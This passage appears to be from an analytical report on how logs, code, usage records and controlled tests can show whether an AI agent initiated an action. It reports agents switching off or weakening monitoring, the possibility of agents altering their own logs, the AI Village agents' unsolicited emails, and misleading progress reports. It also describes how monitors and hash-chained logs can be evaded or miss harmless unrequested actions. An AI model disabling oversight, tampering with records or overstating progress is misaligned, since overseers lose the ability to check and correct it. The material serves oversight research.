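Lewis looks for speed instead. An account called eudaemon_0 published 310 posts and 6,224 comments in eleven days, and 19 per cent of its comments came less than a second after the previous one. In one pair, comments of 704 and 763 characters arrived less than a thousandth of a second apart. No one can type that fast, so such patterns rule out a person writing and submitting each comment by hand at that moment. But a person could still have given the instruction that produced the whole batch, or approved the comments before a program sent them, so Lewis's conclusion that the patterns rule out human puppeteering is a little too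 strong.

The content of eudaemon_0's reply is more informative than its speed. On 4 February, another account announced that eudaemon_0 had merged with its protocol. Six minutes later, eudaemon_0 denied it and advised readers to check who had written a post before trusting it. A script with fixed text could not have answered a claim that nobody had foreseen, so a model or a person must have written the reply. Even if a model wrote it, the model may not have chosen to reply. Under scripted orchestration with one model step, a program could send every mention of the account's name to a model and publish whatever came back. Knowing whether the account ignored other mentions, and whether its code allowed it to, would help distinguish these cases.

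### Automation without evidence of choice

Four other accounts on Moltbook were at least as fast, and nothing suggests that they were agents acting on their own initiative. EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone together wrote 131,399 comments, about 32 per cent of the comments in the first version of Li's data. Almost all of their comments with usable timestamps were posted on 5 February, when the four accounts together averaged more than one comment a second.

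The accounts also worked together. On 877 posts where at least two of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and three-quarters of the gaps were under a minute. They usually chose posts with few upvotes and reached them about 12 minutes after publication, compared with 2.4 hours for other commenters. This pattern looks like the work of a program that takes new posts from a list and has each account comment in turn. The study attributes the accounts to a single human operator.

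The timing evidence for automation could hardly be stronger, but it contains no sign of a decision. A short loop could select every new post and submit a comment from each account. The comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, and the study takes this as a sign of several operators or a mixture of prompt templates. A language model that supplied only the wording could also produce this variety.

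An agent could also have written the loop. But it would have decided to do so before the first comment, and the comment times would be the same if a person had written the loop.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, had a little more evidence than timing. They collected 303 task listings in February 2026 from RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace where AI agents can offer people paid tasks. The site's server recorded that 99 listings came from software through a programming interface and 204 through the ordinary web page. The site's field for the type of poster was useless because it read "human" for 300 of the 303.

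They then looked for three signs of automation. The first was posting in bursts. Among the listings from software, 41.8 per cent came less than a minute after the previous one, compared with 16.7 per cent of those from the web page. The busiest account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. The second sign was reuse of templates. They measured this by how similar the titles were and found 55 groups of near-duplicates.

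The third sign was a callback, an address where the worker should send results. Some listings gave 127.0.0.1, which on any computer means that computer itself, so a worker elsewhere could not reach the poster's machine that way. The mistake suggests that software inserted the address and that nobody read the listing carefully before it went out.

Together, these signs make it unlikely that a person wrote and posted every listing separately. But Mehta and Deshkumar warn that a listing posted by software may not come from an autonomous AI, because a person can use the programming interface directly or supervise an agent that does. If anything, template reuse suggests a script. In one series of listings, workers were to telephone an organisation and report what they learned to a callback address. A fixed program could have posted those listings and collected the answers without a model.

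Their most suggestive case is an account that used the names "Cursor Agent" and "User" and posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a programming tool. It may have been a coding agent that decided to hire help with part of its work, perhaps without the developer's knowledge. But the median gap between its listings, 84 seconds, would also fit a developer who told the agent to post seven jobs and watched it do so.

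## What logs, code and usage records can show

A trace is a record of a run's trigger, inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results. A trace of the session behind the "Cursor Agent" job listings would probably show whether an agent decided to post them or a developer told it to. If it contains a message asking for seven listings, a person requested them.

### What a trace has to contain

The questions about goal, trigger, choice and permission each require different entries:

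- To find out who set the goal, an investigator needs the version of every instruction file and note that the model received, and the account that last changed each one.
- To find out what started the run, the investigator needs the type and time of the trigger and every human message since the previous run.
- To find out who chose the action, the investigator needs the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results, and the options it declined.
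- To find out who permitted the action, the investigator needs the permission in force, the version of the rules, and the gateway's decision.

The following invented trace covers a night on which the dependency agent updates a template library that no security notice mentions.

| Time | Entry | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00:00 | Trigger: scheduled job "nightly-deps" | The clock started the run |
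| 2:00:01 | Human messages since the last run: none | Nobody requested the update in a message |
| 2:00:01 | AGENTS.md, version 14, last changed in March from a maintainer's account: "Keep the dependencies safe and the tests passing" | A maintainer set the goal and left the action open |
| 2:00:01 | MEMORY.md, version 61, last changed by the agent; no mention of the template library | The agent's notes contained no plan for this update |
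| 2:00:02 | Task delegation, rules version 9, expires 3:00; covers updates and draft change requests | The maintainers permitted this type of action in advance |
| 2:01:10 | Tool call: list new versions. Result: logging library, template library, test runner | The agent had three updates to choose from |
| 2:02:35 | Tool call: read the release notes for all three | The agent gathered information before acting |
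| 2:03:20 | Model output: "The template library fixes a file-access fault. Update it and leave the others." | This is the agent's stated reason, which needs other support |
| 2:03:25 | Tool call: update the template library. Tests pass | The model requested this update |
| 2:10:05 | Gateway: draft change request allowed | The action was within the permission |
| 2:10:30 | Run ends, with no update to the other two packages | The agent left two available updates alone |

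An investigator needs several of these entries together to conclude that the agent initiated the update. Nobody sent a message, no file mentioned the template library, and the agent had alternatives. Without the notes, the investigator couldn't rule out that the agent had made the choice on an earlier night, as it did with the date library in the five-night example.

Evidence of declined options is the hardest to obtain, because a log normally records actions, and leaving a package alone isn't one. In this trace, the indirect evidence is the list of new versions and the absence of two tool calls. A script that updates any package whose release notes contain "file-access fault" could have left much the same list and the same update, so the investigator also needs the code to rule that out.

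### A heartbeat leaves no task record

OpenClaw keeps background task records for isolated scheduled jobs, subagents and other detached work, but according to its documentation, a heartbeat creates none. An owner who checks only those records would find the isolated job that ran at 2:00 but not the heartbeat that ran at 2:30, even if the heartbeat updated a package.

The session transcript may still contain the exchange. If the checklist has tasks with their own intervals, the session data also includes the time each one last ran. OpenClaw updates these times only after a run completes its normal reply, so a run that crashed halfway could change a package without updating them. OpenClaw also reports a reason when it skips a heartbeat because the checklist is empty or no task is due. Those reports help distinguish a night when the model ran but took no action from one when it was never called.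 The code host's log would show any change made through the agent's account.

Heartbeat prompts appear in the transcript as user messages, so an agent at the default interval may receive 48 "user messages" a day that no person wrote. An investigator who counts user messages would wrongly conclude that someone was prompting the agent around the clock. OpenClaw flags these runs internally and separately stores the time of the last real message from a user or channel, which heartbeats don't change. A run labelled as a heartbeat can also begin with a person's request, because an owner can trigger an immediate heartbeat and attach a text such as "Check for urgent follow-ups".

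### Reading the code without running it

For the simplest systems, the code can settle whether a model chose the action. If the nightly script contains no call to a language model, no model chose the update. If it contains one call, a reader can trace the output to see whether it affects only the wording of a change request or also what the program does next. This works only if the inspected code is the code that ran and it doesn't fetch instructions from elsewhere.

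In *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues turned this kind of reading into a scoring method and applied it to ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. Three researchers rated each application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents interact, how it involves people, and how well users can observe it.

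Settings in the code determine most of the ratings. An application scores higher on actions if the developer has left arbitrary code execution on, and higher on environment if it runs outside a protective container. On interaction, it gets a middle rating if the number of rounds is capped and the highest rating if there is no cap. The human_input_mode setting determines whether an agent consults a person after every step, only about when to stop, or never. Eight of the ten applications received the highest rating for actions, and seven received it for operating without human input.

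The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.67 for interaction and 0.65 for human involvement, but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools, which are harder to assess. The method takes few resources and avoids the risk of running an unfamiliar agent.

These scores describe what a system can do without a person, not what it chose to do. Two dependency agents with identical code would get the same scores even if one were told to install every published security fix at 2 a.m. and the other to keep the dependencies safe. The second would have far more to decide. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings leave out how specific an agent's goals are, and that code inspection can't capture behaviour that appears only when the system runs.

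Even a setting that calls for human input at every step doesn't prove that a person took part. In AutoGen, an agent with this setting may still continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. The trace might then show that nobody had answered for weeks, even though the code includes a human checkpoint.

When a model chooses the steps, the code is the same every night, whether the agent updates the template library, replaces the date library or does nothing. The code can show that the model was able to choose among these actions, but only the trace can show which one it took on a given night and what it had read beforehand.

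### How long agents work between human inputs

The companies that run agents have far more records than outsiders do, but they use most of them to measure agents' independence from supervision. The largest published example, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), analyses millions of interactions from two sources. One is Claude Code, a single product for which Anthropic has whole sessions. The other is Anthropic's API, which provides individual tool calls from thousands of customers that Anthropic cannot reliably link into sessions.

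For Claude Code, the study measures the length of a turn, from when the model starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly.

Anthropic calls turn length "an imperfect proxy for autonomy", and it is an even worse proxy for self-initiated action. A developer might ask Claude Code to run the tests against every version of a library since 2020, which could take three hours and leave the model nothing important to decide. The dependency agent might need 90 seconds to choose an update that nobody requested. The data also come from interactive sessions, where a person normally starts the turn, so they are a poor source of evidence about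 work that no person started.

Turn length also depends on how fast the model writes. Anthropic offers a mode in which one of its models writes 2.5 times faster. If a 45-minute turn consisted entirely of the model writing, that mode would cut it to 18 minutes without changing any of the agent's choices. Clarifying questions also shorten turns, because each one ends the turn. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An agent that decides to raise a problem therefore looks less autonomous by this measure than one that carries on regardless.

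The study also found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary, which is plausible. But this is a change in how people give permission, and a developer who approves every step of an update in advance has still requested it.

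These approval rates also predate 14 August 2026, when Claude Code began using an automatic classifier by default to approve most tool calls for Pro, Max and Team subscribers, according to The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026). An automatically approved action in a later session may therefore reflect the default setting rather than a user's growing trust.

Anthropic had Claude rate the autonomy of API calls from 1 to 10, where low scores meant following explicit instructions and high scores meant operating independently. System health checks during heartbeats averaged 8.0, among the highest scores reported. Automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6. A preset rule can send such reminders, so the ratings seem to depend more on whether a person was involved than on whether the agent chose to act.

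By Claude's ratings, a person was also involved in some way in 73 per cent of tool calls. Anthropic checked a sample by hand and found that the ratings sometimes included human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. A transcript can contain a person's text without that person directing anything, for example when the agent's job is to moderate the message.

Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an internal Anthropic study from October 2026, which found that agents' working hours overtook those of employees in March and that by August the interactive agents worked six times as many hours as the people directing them. The Russian technology site iXBT points out in *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) that these hours measure computing and tool use, not useful output. Agents also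 spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person, so a session left open for ten hours overnight may include eight hours of inactivity.

### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article was headlined *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The definition behind the figure is narrower than "leads" or "drives", which both suggest that Claude decides what to investigate.

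Anthropic used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines the levels. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it identifies a problem, works out what to do, and develops, tests and deploys a solution on its own. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5.

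At AL4 a person has normally chosen the task, so the 26 per cent measures how much of the requested work Claude carries out and doesn't count the projects Claude started. The zero at AL5 doesn't count those projects either, because that level requires the AI to do everything from finding the problem to deploying the solution. An agent that noticed a fault nobody had mentioned and drafted a repair for review would have initiated the work without reaching AL5.

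Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. In July, its researchers sampled 20 per cent of the activity each week, and an agent based on Claude classified 15,000 tasks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*. Claude was therefore rating work that Claude had helped to do. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The records can also omit human contributions. If a researcher had the idea in a corridor and typed a one-line prompt, Slack might contain only Claude's detailed progress reports.

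METR later examined Anthropic's data and interviewed its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of a recent speed-up in progress to AI, with wide uncertainty, but that researchers used the models mainly as assistants. Agents can therefore contribute a great deal to work that people started. Before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement more than usual.

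### The AI Village emails

AI Village, a public experiment, is one of the few places where the four questions can be applied to real logs. Sage, the non-profit that runs it, gives a group of agents their own computers, a shared chat and a goal, and publishes what they do. On 22 December 2025, the organiser Adam Binksmith told ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces his message, in which he did not mention email and said that an act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

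The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails, including one on Christmas Day to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, who responded furiously on social media. For *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) downloaded the transcripts behind the project's public replay page and used Claude Code to extract the relevant entries.

At 18:37 UTC, Claude Opus 4.5 reported that it had found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of one of his code changes, which reveals the author's email. It had typed the address by the time its computer session ended, and it added the subject line and six paragraphs over the next two sessions. At 18:43 it reported that it had sent the email and listed Brendan Eich, Linus Torvalds and Ken Thompson as possible next recipients. Pike's screenshot, a record from outside the project, supports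 the log. It shows that the email arrived at 5:43 a.m., which is 18:43 UTC in a time zone eleven hours ahead.

A person set the goal, and the organisers ran the agents for several hours a day. The published message didn't require any agent to email Pike. Another agent, Gemini 3 Pro, had planned to fix software bugs, and Opus had considered other recipients. The choice of Pike was therefore self-initiated, unless a human message is missing from the record. The organisers had given each agent a Google Workspace account so that it could act in the real world, and they had not yet forbidden unsolicited emails like the one to Pike.

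Willison objects that the organisers let agents contact strangers without human review, and argues that a human should still make that decision. The organisers had some warning, because in an earlier two-week period Claude agents in the village had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, most containing errors and many to invented addresses. Binksmith conceded that he should probably have changed the instructions then. On 26 December, after complaints, he told the agents to stop writing to people who hadn't contacted them first. The organisers' failure to act sooner bears on their responsibility, but it doesn't mean they chose Pike.

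The same case shows why a summary can't replace a trace. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the narrative of the week that AI Digest publishes, which carries a warning that it might contain inaccuracies. The narrative dates the discovery of a complaint from Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, to 18:10 on 25 December, but Opus's own list puts its email to him at what would be 18:28 UTC that day. Another agent may have written to him earlier, but the same passage of the narrative also quotes an agent's comment on Binksmith's new policy, which suggests that the discovery happened the following day.

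### Gaps, alterations and the agent's own explanation

Only a complete trace with no human message is good evidence that nobody prompted the agent. A person could have edited an instruction file, typed a command outside the chat or deleted an entry afterwards. An agent with write access to its log folder could also change the logs. The OpenAI agents described earlier switched off or weakened monitoring during coding jobs.

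One safeguard is to give each log entry a fingerprint that depends on the previous one:

*h*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *e*ᵢ is the entry and H is a function whose output changes if any part of its input does. Altering one entry changes every later fingerprint, so anyone with an earlier copy of the latest fingerprint can detect the change. The copy has to be kept where neither the agent nor the operator can alter it, because otherwise either could rebuild the whole chain. The method also can't recover an event that the software never recorded. To find such events, an investigator has to compare the trace with independent records, such as the code host's log or the model provider's bills.

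Someone also has to read the records. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint. Each week, automated monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 cases reached a person. The monitoring is designed to catch threats, so a harmless action that nobody requested would probably never be among those 50.

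An agent's explanation of why it acted is not reliable evidence that it chose to act. If a maintainer asks in the morning why it updated the template library, the model has no memory of the decision beyond the transcript and the files. Its answer may be correct, but it could give an equally fluent account of its reasons if a script had picked the library and the model had only written the summary. A question such as "Did you decide this yourself?" is also leading. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, Ash apologised for conduct it knew about only from a transcript someone had pasted in.

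An agent's statements about its actions are easier to check than its statements about its motives. After emailing Pike, Opus declared the act of kindness complete. It noted that it had clicked Send and that the count in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59, details that could be checked against the mailbox. But the goal required confirmation, and Pike had given none, so the act didn't count. An investigator who relied on Opus's progress reports would count the emails correctly but be misled about whether it was meeting its objective.

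Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, because the model has that text in its context when it chooses. OpenClaw can deliver this reasoning with a heartbeat's message so that owners can see why the agent contacted them, but the option is off by default. The reasoning may still leave out something that influenced the choice, such as a line in an old note. In the template library case, the agent's stated reason implies that it would have left the library alone if the release notes had not mentioned a file-access fault. One night's trace can't confirm that, but a second run with altered release notes could test it.

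## Tests that change the goal, the surroundings or the human's presence

A programmer with a full record of the dependency agent's past year could write a script that reproduces its updates. The script would list each night's notices and new versions alongside the update the agent made. Watching both systems on ordinary nights would distinguish them only when something happened that wasn't on the list, which could take months on a quiet project.

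A tester who can change the situation doesn't have to wait for it to change. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) describe a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as any device built to do so, but it doesn't adapt if somebody widens the pipe.

### Five tests on the dependency project

The tester works on a copy of the project, with private copies of the package registry and the security notices, so no test change reaches the real application. Each test changes one thing and keeps the start time at two o'clock.

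To find out whether a person is running the work, the tester has the maintainers and the operator step away for a week. They send no messages, answer no requests and have no access to the machine or the project's accounts. If the updates stop, they probably depended on a person. If they continue, the tester still has to check that nobody queued the week's prompts beforehand.

An agent may also go quiet when people leave. *OpenLife* (2026) sorted the Discord messages of six agents by whether they were triggered by a human, another agent or nothing external. Early on, the agents were almost entirely reactive. As more agents joined, they reacted to each other more, but self-initiated activity stayed low. The tester should therefore also block messages from other agents, which can keep an agent busy after people leave. Moltbook's shutdown was an unplanned test of this kind, but too many things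 changed at once to draw firm conclusions from it.

Another test gives the system nothing to do. The registry has no new versions, there are no notices, and the project's tests pass. A well-designed script or agent would leave the project alone, so the test tells them apart only if one of them acts anyway. An agent might decide to tidy a configuration file nobody had complained about.

The tester can also block the usual route and leave another permitted one open. Suppose the main registry stops responding, but the maintainers also allow the use of a mirror, a second site with the same packages. The script reports a connection error and stops, unless its author wrote a fallback. An agent should find the mirror in the project's documents and use it. The tester has to record which route the agent took, because an agent that gets in with a stolen key has also adapted, but without permission.

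In the fourth test, the tester keeps the schedule but changes the objective, rewriting the instruction in AGENTS.md as "keep the application quick to start and the tests passing". Two updates are available that night, but only one change request is allowed. One update fixes a security hole and the other shortens the start-up time. The agent should now choose the one that shortens the start-up time. The script never reads the instruction, so it makes the same update as before.

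Finally, the tester keeps the objective and changes which action achieves it. Normally the newest version of the image library is the safest, but in this test it has a security hole that the previous version doesn't. A notice describes the hole, and the project's tests pass with either version. The script installs the newest version as usual, while an agent trying to keep the project safe should stay with the older one.

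| Test | Nightly script | Human-run pipeline | Agent with a standing objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the human | Continues | Stops | Continues, and leaves requests for approval waiting |
| Leave nothing to do | Logs that nothing is new | The person finds no work | Does nothing, or invents work |
| Block the usual route, leave a permitted one open | Stops with an error | The person finds the other route | Uses the other route |
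| Change the objective, not the schedule | Makes the same update | Changes if the person knows of the new objective | Chooses a different update at the same hour |
| Keep the objective, change what achieves it | Installs the newest version | Holds back if the person reads the notice | Holds back |

A person would pass the last three tests as easily as an agent, so the tester should run them while people are locked out of the system.

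Hybrids give mixed results, so the pattern across all five tests is more informative than any single result. A script that prompts a model with "Is this update safe to propose?" would probably hold back the bad image library, because the model reads the notice. It would still stop when the registry failed, and the new objective would not affect it unless its prompt included the text of AGENTS.md.

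### Would the system act differently in a different world?

The test with the faulty image library comes closest to the definition Kenton and colleagues propose, in which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule a system uses to pick an action based on what it observes.

Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse heads right, its chance of finding the cheese is

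*p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. Now the experimenter moves the cheese so that *q* = 0.1, and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. The two chances swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese starts heading left. If the experimenter had also changed the ice so that *p* = 0.25, heading right would again give 0.70. A mouse that adapted perfectly would then look as though it had noticed nothing, which is a good reason to change one thing at a time.

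The agent also has to be able to learn of the change. If the tester plants a vulnerability in the image library but publishes no notice, even an excellent agent will install the library. Before counting a failure, the tester should confirm from the trace that the agent read the notice.

The method of Kenton and colleagues can also separate ends from means. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse stands, a mouse that cares only about cheese stops responding to changes in the ice. In the dependency project, the tester could release new versions and state in the release notes that they contain no fixes. An agent whose goal is safety would have little reason to install them, but one whose own notes have gradually changed from "stay safe" to "stay up to date" would install them anyway.

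By this definition a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on even if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent. So do a script and its author. If the author reads an error message and adds a fallback, the pair has adapted, so nobody may edit the code during the tests.

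Kenton and colleagues hold that a policy learned by reinforcement learning (training by reward) is generally not an agent by itself, because it stops changing when training ends. A language model's weights don't change from night to night either. One could therefore object that an agent which reads a notice and holds back an update is following a fixed policy that covers notices, as a script with a rule about notices would. The objection is fair, and I think it can't be answered from the definition alone.

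 The practical difference is where the response came from: a programmer wrote the script's response to that situation, and nobody wrote the agent's.

### Two descriptions of the same behaviour

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between script and agent into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by a goal that it pursues with some rate of error. An observer who starts out undecided then computes

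P(agent | behaviour) = *M*g / (*M*g + *M*d)

Here *M*g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals considered, and *M*d is the same average over all the rules.

One test of this method used a triangle moving through a grid that contained four coloured balloons. The triangle could be an agent with one of the balloons as its goal, or a device following a rule that based each move on the previous move and whatever was in front of it. The result favoured an agent by about 940 to 1 when the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, and a device by more than 200 million to 1 when it ran in circles for 25 steps.

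This method can miss an agent that changes its goal. In one trial, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon and then turned to the green one. The agent description fitted far better than the device description when the model allowed such switches, but worse when the model assumed one fixed goal. The dependency agent also moves between subgoals, so a tester who expects it to pursue only one may mistake it for a script.

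Kenton and colleagues object that the calculation uses only what a system actually does. It can therefore wrongly classify a system as an agent when the system's fixed responses happen to be ideal, like those of the rock in the pipe. The method also works poorly when there are very few possible actions, because a rule such as "always update" is as short as any description of a goal. Applying the same reasoning to the results of deliberate tests reduces the first problem.

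### Three successes, and what the author foresaw

Suppose the dependency system passes the last three tests in the table. Assume that an agent responds correctly to each changed situation with probability 0.6, and that a script does so by luck with probability 0.02, as it would if it picked one of 50 possible responses at random. If the results are independent, the evidence favours an agent by

(0.6 / 0.02)³ = 30³ = 27,000 to 1

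The observer multiplies this by the odds before the tests. If scripts outnumber agents ten to one among such systems, the final odds are 2,700 to 1.

If the script's author wrote a branch for each of the three situations, the script passes every time, and the ratio is 0.6³ / 1³ = 0.216 to 1. The same three successes then favour the script by about 4.6 to 1, because an agent would sometimes have failed.

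| Situations the author foresaw | Odds in favour of an agent after three successes |
|---|---|
| None | 27,000 to 1 |
| One | 540 to 1 |
| Two | 10.8 to 1 |
| All three | 0.216 to 1 |

An observer rarely knows which row applies. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the author foresaw everything and a 90 per cent chance that they foresaw nothing, the odds are only about 2.2 to 1. A fourth success of the same kind would lower them to about 1.3 to 1, because a script whose author foresaw everything would pass that test too. The strength of the evidence therefore depends more on how unlikely the author was to anticipate the tests than on how many the system passes.

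A script can cover thousands of cases with one rule, such as "hold back any package that a notice mentions", and a script that does nothing whenever something looks unusual would pass any test in which holding back is correct. Such a rule also makes the results dependent on each other, so multiplying three ratios exaggerates the evidence. The tests should require different responses, such as holding one package back, fetching another from the mirror and choosing a third for its speed. Ideally, the operator first deposits a copy of the code, and then somebody who hasn't seen it invents the situations.

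### How well a goal predicts the choices

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision with *n* options, it is

MEG = E[log *q*(*a*)] + log *n*

Here *a* is the action the system takes, *q*(*a*) is the probability that a model of a goal-seeker assigns to that action, and E is the average over the system's choices. The model's success at reaching the goal can range from none, through random, to perfect, and the calculation uses the level that best predicts the system's actions.

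If a mouse knows where the cheese is and heads towards it 80 per cent of the time, the best model also gives that choice a probability of 0.8. With natural logarithms, the score is then −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

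The nightly script chooses between the newest version of a library and the previous one, and it always picks the newest. On ordinary nights the newest version is always the safe one, so the script gets a perfect score of 0.69, while an agent that picks the safe version 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19. If the tester makes the newest version unsafe on half of the nights, the script is right only half of the time and scores 0. An agent that is still right 80 per cent of the time on both kinds of night still scores 0.19.

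The maximum score rises with the number of options, from 0.69 for a choice between two versions to about 3.7 for a choice among 40 packages when only one is right. MacDermott and colleagues also found that the score for a given goal fell as they made that goal easier to reach. A night when any of ten updates would satisfy the objective is therefore a poor test.

Computing MEG requires running alternative policies in the same surroundings, so observation alone is not enough. The result also depends on what the tester measures. Any system that always responds in the same way looks perfectly directed towards its own outputs, so scoring a language model on the text it writes reveals little. For the dependency agent, the tester should measure which versions end up in the project, not how well the agent argues for them.

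### When an agent has the ability but doesn't use it

The figure of 0.6 in the example allows for agents that fail. A failure may mean that an agent couldn't find the mirror, or that it could have and didn't try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's result with what it could achieve if it used all its abilities:

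goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give a tower of 15 cm, full use of its abilities would give one of 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three to five simulated blocks, running each model 30 times per setting. They also tested each part of a task separately to estimate the models' abilities. Most models didn't fully use their abilities, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. The shortfall was clearest in measuring the blocks. Each reading had an error of about 10 per cent, so repeated readings would have helped, but every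 model took fewer readings when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it took only one reading of each.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what its abilities allowed. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents, but the same method can be used to test them. Before blocking the registry, the tester can ask the dependency agent directly to fetch a package from the mirror. If it succeeds but still gives up when the main registry fails at night, it is failing to use an ability it has.

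Stakes may affect a model's work less than its stated preferences suggest. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave seven models pairs of prompts for the same piece of writing, which differed only in what would happen if the text succeeded, such as whose lives it would save. Judges who couldn't see the stakes compared the two texts. The study reports a gap between the models' preferences and their performance. So if a tester raises the stakes in the objective and the work doesn't change, that doesn't show that a script produced it.

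### Old goals in the agent's notes

Changing an agent's objective is harder than editing one line, because the agent's history still reflects the old objective. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) told agents to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. Recent models largely kept to this goal under pressure to abandon it, but when they were given a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted from it, they often drifted too.

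The dependency agent might similarly read seven months of notes about security and keep choosing security fixes after the instruction has changed, which would look like a script's result. The tester can run the test twice, once with the old notes and once without. A script that reads neither the notes nor the instruction will do the same thing both times.

An agent's goal may also change only partly. *Technical Report* (2025) studied goal drift in conversations, the longest of which exceeded 140,000 tokens. The goals that models stated at the end generally matched their behaviour, and the longer the models had worked towards an intermediate goal, the further their stated goals moved from the original. When a switch of goals was the only pressure to drift, the models that drifted almost always described a mixture of the two goals. An agent that chooses the faster start-up on some nights and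 the security fix on others may also be pursuing a mixture of goals.

### Random output and imitation

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so a different update on the test night doesn't prove that the change caused it. If the agent holds back the image library on three of ten ordinary nights, holding it back on one test night is weak evidence that the change mattered. If it does so on nine of ten nights when a notice warns against the new version, the notice probably made the difference. Randomness can also make the comparison of descriptions misleading. Orseau and colleagues' triangle scored 92 per cent "device" after 100 random moves, although no rule had produced them and neither description fitted well.

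Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used repeated runs to test whether a model was responding to its goal or to the appearance of its surroundings. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. Its moves became less accurate as the grids grew and the walls multiplied. The researchers then changed the grids without changing their difficulty, by reflecting, rotating or transposing them, or by swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance, as one would expect if it was responding to the task and not to a familiar layout.

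Tests with a useless key revealed more. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In a third grid, which had two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time.

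One explanation is that the model has learned from its training text that people in such puzzles collect keys. A model that imitates a careful maintainer may likewise update packages because careful maintainers do so. Similarly, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in psychological tests some models answer questions about other people's false beliefs much as humans do, but nobody yet knows how similar the underlying mechanisms are.

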